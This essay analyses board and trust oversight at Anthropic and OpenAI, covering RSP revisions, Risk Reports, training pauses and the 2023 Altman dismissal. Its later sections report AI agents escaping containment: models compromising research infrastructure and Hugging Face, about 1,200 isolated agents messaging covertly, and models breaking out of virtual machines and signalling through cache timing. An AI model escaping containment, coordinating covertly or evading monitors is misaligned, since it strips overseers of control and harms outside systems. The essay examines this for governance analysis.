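The board originally had a say over the tests that come before any decision about a model. Anthropic removed it in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for directors to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy provides some evidence that this was a practical problem. The company admitted that staff had replaced the autonomy tasks named in version 1.0 with tests they considered stronger, although the old wording could be read as requiring a policy change first. Directors who meet a few times a year aren't well placed to choose between two sets of autonomy tasks.

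To some extent, the board still has a right to approve the standard that tests must meet, with the details left to staff, because it approves the policy and the policy contains the thresholds. But as far as the changelog shows, directors no longer have to review how staff will measure a model's dangers at a fixed point before a decision.

The marginal-risk argument is older than the approval rule. Williams and Freund found that version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 then made the argument part of the ordinary process for deciding whether to go ahead. Adding a vote at that point made sense because executives were now much more likely to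 use the argument.

The trust has gained the most since then. In April 2026, two months after the rewrite, it received powers over external review. These powers are modest, but they let trustees who have no technical staff ask qualified reviewers whether the executives are right.

### Is being told enough?

When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the LTBT in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as providing "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes a more modest role, in which the trust advises leadership on major decisions involving AI risks. Outside the marginal-risk exception, the trust's role under the RSP is closer to CNA's description.

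Notification isn't control by the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, because a trustee who receives a report after executives have approved it may well be too late to change anything. The trustee can then only try to persuade directors to use their general authority, and the RSP doesn't set aside time for that.

In their assessment of version 3.0, which gives their own views and not GovAI's, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They think this would be a relatively small burden and would "meaningfully increase accountability". They also worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, chooses its own redactions and must undergo independent review only in narrow circumstances. The trust gained the right to request a review after their article came out, which partly addresses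 that concern.

They still came to view the rewrite more favourably than they had at first, mainly because of the Risk Reports, which they thought no other frontier developer matched. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who was cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's committee, has been harsher about Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin included the new RSP in a list of complaints about the company because it dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

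Anthropic defends the rewrite on the grounds that one company can't make AI safe by itself. If it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The RSP therefore separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is a serious argument, and Williams and Freund largely accept it. But it is about how much risk to accept, and it gives no reason why the chief executive and the RSO should usually make that judgement without a board vote.

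The better reasons for leaving decisions with the executives are practical. They know the models, they can act quickly, and a board that had to approve every minor update would soon approve them without reading them. Williams and Freund's proposal mostly avoids this problem, because a capability threshold would limit the votes to the few models that matter most. A test already in the policy could serve as the threshold. Anthropic has to decide whether a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and if so, publish an analysis of the risks when it deploys the model. It could send that analysis to the board and the trust a week before deployment and wait for their approval.

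## Have Anthropic's board or trust ever used these powers?

Anthropic's board has almost certainly used its power to approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company has issued eight new versions since the first, and its rules required the directors to approve each one. There is no public evidence that the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has voted on a Risk Report or stopped a model. By August 2026 the trust had not used its right to request an external review.

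| Power | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board approves policy changes | Eight new versions, and a rule requiring approval | The board approved all eight | Votes, amendments, the trust's advice |
| Both approve a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk | Anthropic rated its risks low or very low in February and August 2026 | Neither report needed a vote | Whether either body voted anyway |
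| Trust requests an external review | No request by August 2026 | METR's reviews came from agreements with Anthropic | Whether trustees asked informally |
| Board hears about breaches | Anthropic disclosed several failures | Some probably reached the board | Which ones, when, and what directors did |
| Board uses its general authority over a release | Anthropic restricted one model and kept another internal | Executives decided, as the RSP provides | Whether directors or trustees pressed them |

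### Eight changes and no recorded votes

Anthropic's changelog for its Responsible Scaling Policy gives the date of each change and usually the reason, but it doesn't record votes or the trustees' advice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires board approval "in consultation with the LTBT", and this requirement is the main evidence that the directors approved the changes. How long they debated them is unknown. Five of the eight changes took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so the board must have dealt with the policy roughly once a month during that period.

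Some of the changes loosened the policy. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. Anthropic said it did this because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in distinct levels.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025. It amended only a footnote, and Anthropic called it a minor revision. But the footnote concerned the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which the company activated later that month for its new model, Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 includes filters to stop users getting help with chemical or biological weapons, and security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

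The footnote listed the thieves Anthropic did not promise to stop. Before the change, it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company who were both very skilled and working for a government. Version 2.2 excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. On 13 May, the standard still covered theft of the weights by a skilled engineer acting for personal reasons, but a day later it did not.

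Anthropic argued that ASL-3 didn't need to cover these people. For biological weapons, it worried mainly that many users would get access to an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For models that automate AI research, it worried mostly about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require stealing weights.

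This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single insider could publish the stolen weights, and everyone who downloaded them would have a model without safeguards. The timing is a bigger problem, because Anthropic lowered the standard just before having to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether it decided the protection was unnecessary or found that it couldn't provide it in time.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a 2026 blog post about later changes, argued that the bar for changing a rule should be much higher when a pending event is about to trigger it. He also accepted that companies must sometimes relax rules, since a rule nobody can ever relax has to be weak from the start. Directors could apply this test fairly easily by asking what had changed apart from the deadline. Anthropic's published explanation for version 2.2 points to no new evidence about insiders.

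### The end of the commitment to pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much bigger decision. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 removed this commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, also said the biggest change in version 3.0 was the move away from implied promises to pause.

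The remaining commitments are in Appendix A, and they depend on Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay until it does. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

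Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and a careless rival has one too. Anthropic has no lead, and it can't say that all its competitors are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. The old commitment would have required it to stop unless it used an escape clause. Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it would have had that freedom anyway.

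Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite, in addition to its argument that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful developers:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were ambiguous too, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
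- Governments had acted slowly. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it the evidence to persuade them and other companies.
- One company might not be able to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

The company added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but preferred to admit the problem before reaching them. That makes version 3.0 easier to defend than version 2.2. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, the rewrite did not cancel an imminent pause.

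Williams and Freund mainly object that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while reporting high risk and deploying anyway won't cause the same reaction. A pause could also have persuaded others that the danger was serious. They are less worried than some critics, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and because the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. But they think Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, and that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

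thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was blunter, calling the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He did count the board and the trust among several "veto points" on big capability advances, which is generous, since the approval rule covers only Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk.

The old commitment worked a little like an approval right, because Anthropic could not go ahead without the safeguards, even if no director called a meeting or won a vote. By approving version 3.0, the board replaced that commitment with a vote of its own in a narrow set of cases. The trustees gained the same vote, but it isn't known whether they supported the change or what they said when the board consulted them.

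### Did the Risk Reports need approval?

Anthropic's board and trust have probably never used these powers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, rated three of its four categories of risk very low, and the fourth, novel chemical and biological weapons, low with substantial uncertainty. The company concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because staying at the frontier let it do useful things, such as advising governments and developing safety practices that others could copy. Neither the report's summary of findings nor its overall risk judgement mentions the board or the trust.

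This argument is about benefits rather than marginal risk, so it doesn't trigger a vote. A sceptical director could reply that the need to stay at the frontier also depends on what competitors do and can justify nearly as much as a marginal-risk argument. Anthropic wrote that the benefits section might matter more to the justification if risks rose, so later reports could rely heavily on it without needing approval from the board or the trust.

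The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but still considered the most serious risks low. It therefore had little need to justify itself by pointing to competitors.

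Until May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups. Version 3.3, which the board should have approved that month, narrowed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August Anthropic reported that its models might give such groups significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic explained that the new wording tracked the threat better. thezvi thought it a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the others. If the directors did approve the change, their vote probably did more to shape the August findings than anything they could do after receiving the report.

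### External reviews the trust didn't request

METR has reviewed parts of both reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. This is a criticism of Anthropic's argument and doesn't mean the risk was high. METR (2026) published the review on 8 May and later updated it, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update described.

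The trust gained its power to request reviews only on 29 April, nine days before that first review came out. Anthropic wrote in February that it was running pilots of external review, so the first review was very probably one of them. Thezvi and The Next Web reported that the trust had not requested a review of the August report. METR later examined parts of that report, but Anthropic could veto publication by one METR team. That doesn't fit the RSP's rules for a formal review, so the trust probably hadn't ordered METR's examination.

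The trustees had good reason to ask. Anthropic had an instance of its Mythos 5 model check a draft section of the August report against internal messages, documents and code. The review, which took 24 minutes, described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized the company for redacting an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, and suggested that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway.

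That review also disclosed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the misalignment rating. It isn't known whether any of them were directors. The board and the trust receive the internal feedback on each report, so they should at least have learned of the dispute. Anthropic may also have briefed the trustees on the rating, and they may have seen no need for a formal review when METR was already involved. Even so, thezvi thought the trustees should request one next time.

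### Was the board told about breaches?

Anthropic has disclosed several failures to follow its own policy. In its 2024 review of the policy's first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety buffer the policy mentioned. It judged that these failures had put no one at much risk. In March 2026 it published a new policy on reporting breaches, which lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

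The August Risk Report disclosed the largest failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody was reviewing the exchanges.

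Anthropic later searched it with another model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read the 62 and a sample of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether or when it told the board about the gap. The company concluded that the gap very probably hadn't increased real-world risk, so it could have decided that it didn't have to notify the directors promptly. The board's quarterly updates would still have covered the gap if an employee had reported it as a possible breach.

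The gap was open when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approved the February report, and Anthropic now admits that the report didn't consider those platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. If directors and trustees had had the right to approve the report, they would have been voting on an account that left out the gap.

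### Who decided the releases of 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding security flaws. It later added about 150 organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which analyses the model's misalignment risks, is dated 7 April. It isn't publicly known whether the board or the trust had any part in restricting the release. Under the RSP, the decision needed the RSO's approval but not the board's or the trust's.

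The trustees were also in a weaker position then, because their right to regular briefings didn't enter the policy until 29 April, three weeks later. Anthropic described the change as formalising the requirement, so it may already have been briefing them. The next Risk Report didn't appear until August. By then Anthropic had found that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the flaw exposed Mythos Preview, without its biological filters, to people who hadn't been chosen to have access. Anthropic fixed the flaw on the day it confirmed the problem.

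It is unclear whether Anthropic's board was responsible for suspending Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June. The RSP gives neither the board nor the trust a specific power to suspend a model. The chief executive could have ordered the suspension, the directors could have done so under their general authority, or a government could have required it. Anthropic revised the RSP on 8 July, but none of the five changes it listed concerned suspensions or who may order them.

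The August report also described an internal model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic had no plans to release. Axios reported that the company wasn't slowing development more broadly. thezvi suggested that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. Withholding it would be a safety decision only if the reason were danger, and none of these reasons requires a board vote.

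### Where better evidence could come from

Dario Amodei is both a director and the chief executive, so when he explains a decision in public, outsiders can't easily tell whether he is describing the board's view or management's. A statement from a non-executive director or a trustee would be better evidence, especially if it identified a decision their advice had changed. Anthropic's announcements of new trustees describe the trust's purpose but don't show that it has carried out that purpose.

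Anthropic, like OpenAI, has filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The public version of its filing should describe the trust's powers more precisely than a blog post would, though it might not list the times anyone has used them.

The RSP also requires Anthropic to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers could check the minutes for the board's approval of all five versions of the policy issued in 2026 and confirm that neither Risk Report required a vote. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish what they find.

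## Do these powers reach training and use inside the company?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule giving its directors a vote before a training run starts or resumes. OpenAI's board may reverse some training decisions if it learns of them in time, while at Anthropic an employee approves such decisions. Both companies paused or delayed training in 2026. Nothing public shows that directors ordered any of those pauses or delays or had a say in when they ended.

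Powers over release make most sense if a model becomes dangerous when outsiders can use it. That is roughly true of misuse, since criminals can't get help from a model they can't reach, unless they steal it. But a model can also cause harm by itself before release. Developers now train and test models as agents, which work through long tasks on their own by running code and using other software, and an agent may spend weeks doing this on the developer's computers before anyone considers releasing it.

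### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site they had not been told to target.

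METR (2026) investigated the attack and found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

This did not require OpenAI to release anything. The decisions that mattered were to reduce the models' safeguards and to trust the test environment to contain the models. A board that voted only on releases would not have voted on either decision.

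After retrospective testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Transformer, a publication about AI, wrote more generally that models "are running without guardrails inside AI companies". It also questioned how effective the public safeguards were, because the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

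### What the two policies cover

If a model under development reaches the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

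This rule could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said that Astra, the first model it designated Critical, was not involved. The models that broke in were therefore below the threshold at which the framework requires safeguards throughout development.

Once a model is Critical, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the safeguards are good enough for development to continue. The board's power to reverse decisions should cover that judgement, because it is a decision under the framework. The board could order a training run to stop, or overrule a decision to restart one. Below Critical, the framework has no similar rule about whether training may continue, so directors may have no formal decision to reverse and would need to use their general authority over the company.

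OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, only partly covers internal use. Under it, OpenAI applies its risk assessments to models it has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight. That is the right risk to single out after July, but "in some cases" leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide which internal models to assess.

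Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a "relevant" training run needs approval from the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who presumably also decides which runs are relevant.

Anthropic's directors and trustees learn something about internal models from Risk Reports, as they did about Model 2, but these reports describe models that already exist. The trustees could learn about models earlier through their regular briefings on training.

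The one vote that the RSP gives both bodies, on Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, might occasionally apply to training, because the rule refers to "a decision to move forward", which isn't limited to releases. If Anthropic started a dangerous run mainly because its rivals were about to start similar ones, the rule would arguably apply, though the report might not appear until the run had finished.

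### The pauses of 2026

| Decision | Who announced it | Stated reason | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, 7 August | OpenAI | Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | Each activity meets stricter security controls |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning and holds its largest run, announced 18 August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | New safety and security requirements; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
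| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, reported 31 August | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models, September | OpenAI | An agent got around internet restrictions | Proof that the gap was closed, and more security testing; work resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic delays pre-training from November to January | Anthropic, with an explanation from Dario Amodei | Time to improve safeguards | A start in January |

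OpenAI moved quickly on its Astra model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that, after evaluations over the previous few days, the company had concluded "last night" that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. Internal work on the model could not continue until it met stricter controls, including isolated test environments and better protection for the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required this slowdown.

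Directors had little to add at that point, because a company can pause work for a few days without a board meeting. A board vote would matter more when the executives want to resume. OpenAI explained what conditions each activity had to meet before resuming, but it didn't say who would certify that they had been met, and it mentioned neither the board nor its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

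The 18 August announcement covered more of the company's work. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time and let some resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), although in its own post it listed the attack first among the developments that had added urgency.

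According to the post, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams if monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. No board could work to that deadline, and none should be expected to.

OpenAI was much vaguer about who could lift the longer holds. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, as saying that staff would have to wait for as long as it took to bring training up to the new requirements. The end of that wait was less clear than her remark suggests, because the company was writing the requirements while trying to meet them. Whoever decided when they were strict enough therefore also had a lot of control over when training restarted.

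On 28 August OpenAI restarted the largest run, for a future version of Astra, while holding back some smaller experimental runs. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical. The framework lets the board reverse decisions such as resuming a run for the successor to a model that was probably Critical. The directors had at least ten days' public notice that the run was on hold, enough time to ask for a vote on restarting it. OpenAI's account of the restart doesn't mention the directors.

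Anthropic at first claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause was either under way when Anthropic made its claim or began soon afterwards.

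The likely background to the pause is the run of cyber incidents that, as Axios noted, every major AI lab had reported. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer would presumably have had to approve reopening the environments. It isn't known whether anyone consulted the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust about the pause, or told them before the public heard.

OpenAI paused training of its top models in September after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff weren't sure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The incident happened a month after OpenAI set out who should pause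 a run and how fast.

OpenAI abandoned training of that model. It also paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more testing. These were the clearest conditions it set for lifting any of its 2026 pauses, but OpenAI would again judge for itself whether it had met them.

Before resuming, OpenAI had its own models try to reach the internet, cross an internal security boundary, or contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026) reported that the models escaped from their virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to contain them, by exploiting several software flaws in turn. Some agents passed information to each other by measuring how long the processor took to fetch data from its memory cache. OpenAI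 blocked these routes and found considerably fewer new flaws as testing went on, but it warned that more capable future models might find others, so the decision to resume still took considerable judgement.

Somebody at OpenAI therefore had to decide that testing was turning up few enough new flaws to restart training. A reasonable person could have asked for two more weeks of testing, or accepted the risk because the company had already learned most of what it could from this kind of testing. Training restarted on 1 October without access to the live internet, and OpenAI plans to keep that restriction until progress in safety justifies lifting it. Infobae's account of the restart doesn't mention a role for the SSC or the board. Executives will have another chance to consult them when deciding whether to lift the internet restriction.

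Anthropic's delay is the only one of these decisions made before a training run began. Amodei sits on the board, so at least one director knew about the delay. The trustees may have heard about it too, if their briefings on training are frequent enough. But the RSP didn't require a vote to delay the run and won't require one to start it in January.

### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers have long used safety cases in safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI's September guidelines would extend the idea to training by requiring something like a safety case before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

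The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misaligned behaviour. Under the main recommendations, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if this reaches a set level. If an agent does something dangerous, the system should alert the person on call and pause the run automatically.

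OpenAI already had a safety case of some kind for the run that went wrong in September. OpenAI says this case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitor detected the attempt, but the model was able to reach the internet.

This example is useful to directors because a safety case sets out assumptions that people outside the research team can question. A director doesn't need to understand network settings to ask what would happen if the model reached the internet, or who would stop the run. Asking who would stop the run might have exposed the confusion that later let it continue for two and a half hours. Directors would find it much harder to question a general assurance that the training environment was secure.

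OpenAI wrote in its introduction to the guidelines that safety documentation "should be required" and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It did not propose that directors should see this documentation, or say who would require it.

OpenAI has since begun requiring an approved safety justification for any research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report. This is close to an approval right over part of its research. The Control Room service gives each job its own identifier and can cut off a job's access to a model within 35 seconds, and OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. The Insider doesn't say who approves the justifications, but it is presumably staff, since these jobs include ordinary experiments, tests and data processing.

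The SSC couldn't sensibly approve each of those jobs, but it could approve the standard that a justification must meet and vote only on the largest runs.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not pre-training, so they wouldn't have affected a decision like Anthropic's to delay its next model. They also don't cover internal deployment.

Outside assessors may fill some of this gap. OpenAI signed up four organisations in November and said their first work would focus on models during training and internal use, "complementing our safety cases". thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against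 the company, and whether anyone would notice.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The reports would give directors evidence about training that hadn't come from the executives. Unless Apollo briefs them earlier, directors may not see that evidence until OpenAI has started or resumed several more training runs.

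### Review at each stage

In its November post, OpenAI described different safeguards for each of its three stages. During research, it contains models in isolated environments. During internal deployment, it tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely. After release, it also guards against misuse by customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and the SSC oversees the company's judgements about whether the safeguards are adequate.

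If the SSC saw the evidence before a model moved from research to internal deployment, it could object before staff gave the model access to the company's systems. OpenAI hasn't promised to show the committee the evidence that early, and the committee might read only a summary of these reviews every few months.

The reviews also come too late to have prevented the two incidents that led to many of OpenAI's pauses. The Hugging Face attack took place during internal testing, and the September agent was still in training. Both happened in the research stage, before the review that decides whether a model is ready for internal deployment. To prevent them, a director would have needed a say over the conditions for the research.

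On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a check at an earlier stage that would apply to the whole industry. They argued that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before building systems that pass agreed levels of capability. Anews, a Turkish news site, reported that the first level would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman said the September pause had made OpenAI lose ground to its competitors, and cited it as a reason for common standards. Infocom, a Greek technology site, noted that they left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might play. Neither site reported any proposal that a developer's own board should check the evidence first.

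## What can a board do if executives go ahead anyway?

If executives release a model against the board's wishes, the directors can order other staff to withdraw it, take away the executives' authority over releases, or dismiss them. The first two mostly depend on the power to dismiss, because an executive who has ignored one instruction may well ignore another. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 in a dispute over whether directors could believe him, not over a particular release. He returned within days.

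Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has less direct power over the decision. Its trustees can replace four of the company's seven directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive. There is no public sign that the trustees have used this power to influence a decision about a model.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board first, according to Helen Toner, then a director. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in a 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied in a statement that did not address the claim.

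Executives may have thought the launch of ChatGPT too small to mention to the board. OpenAI called it a research preview, and no published company rule then required anyone to tell directors about a release. OpenAI later promised to brief its Safety and Security Committee on major releases, but executives still have to judge which releases are major.

Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that directors therefore couldn't know how well those processes worked. The disputed claims about joint safety approvals for GPT-4 would be an example if they were inaccurate.

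Toner helped to dismiss Altman, so she has an interest in showing that he deserved it. But *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors also testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them, so part of the case against him now rests on sworn evidence. As with Murati's testimony, the verdict did not settle whether their accounts were true.

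### Five days in November 2023

In October 2023, Toner said, two executives told directors they couldn't trust Altman and sent screenshots and documents to support this. She also accused him of lying to other directors that month to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. She said the directors had already been trying to fix the problem with better structures and procedures.

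On 17 November, four of the six directors voted to dismiss him. One fewer vote would have meant a tie, and he would have kept his job. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its work.

The company turned against the directors almost at once. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed from the board but kept as president, quit in protest. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive they had appointed, moved to rehire Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, one of the four who had voted for the dismissal, said he regretted his part in it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino. Microsoft, already OpenAI's largest investor, could have ended up employing most of the people who built the models, whatever the board decided.

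On 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back. Taylor later said that more than 95% of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for his return and for the directors to resign. Toner didn't dispute that most staff supported him, but said they had been told that the company would otherwise be destroyed. Some stood to make a lot of money from an upcoming share sale, and others feared retaliation if Altman returned. It is hard to tell how many people signed the petition out of fear, but a petition that nearly everyone has signed puts pressure on the rest.

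### The review and Altman's side

The law firm WilmerHale examined Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the board dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI also reported that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, but that the directors had acted hurriedly, without warning key stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

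That last criticism is an important part of Altman's side. Toner acknowledged that he could offer an innocent explanation for any one of her examples. A fuller inquiry might have tested those explanations, or at least given the directors a stronger case to put to the staff. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding is weaker than it may sound, because a board can have good reason to dismiss someone without being obliged to.

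The review warrants some caution. The committee that chose WilmerHale consisted of Taylor and Larry Summers (OpenAI, 2023), who had both joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. OpenAI published only a summary. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, objected that employees, the press and the public never saw the full report.

The finding about product safety doesn't necessarily contradict Toner's account. The directors could have had no objection to any particular model and still believed that they weren't getting accurate information about how OpenAI checked its models. A board in that position doesn't know which release to object to, and dismissal is the only remedy that doesn't require directors to understand the model.

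OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman almost a year after ChatGPT launched. It didn't withdraw ChatGPT, and no release depended on the outcome of the dismissal. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if a chief executive openly defied a board vote on a model. It is better evidence that legal authority over a chief executive can have little effect when the staff prefer the chief executive to the board.

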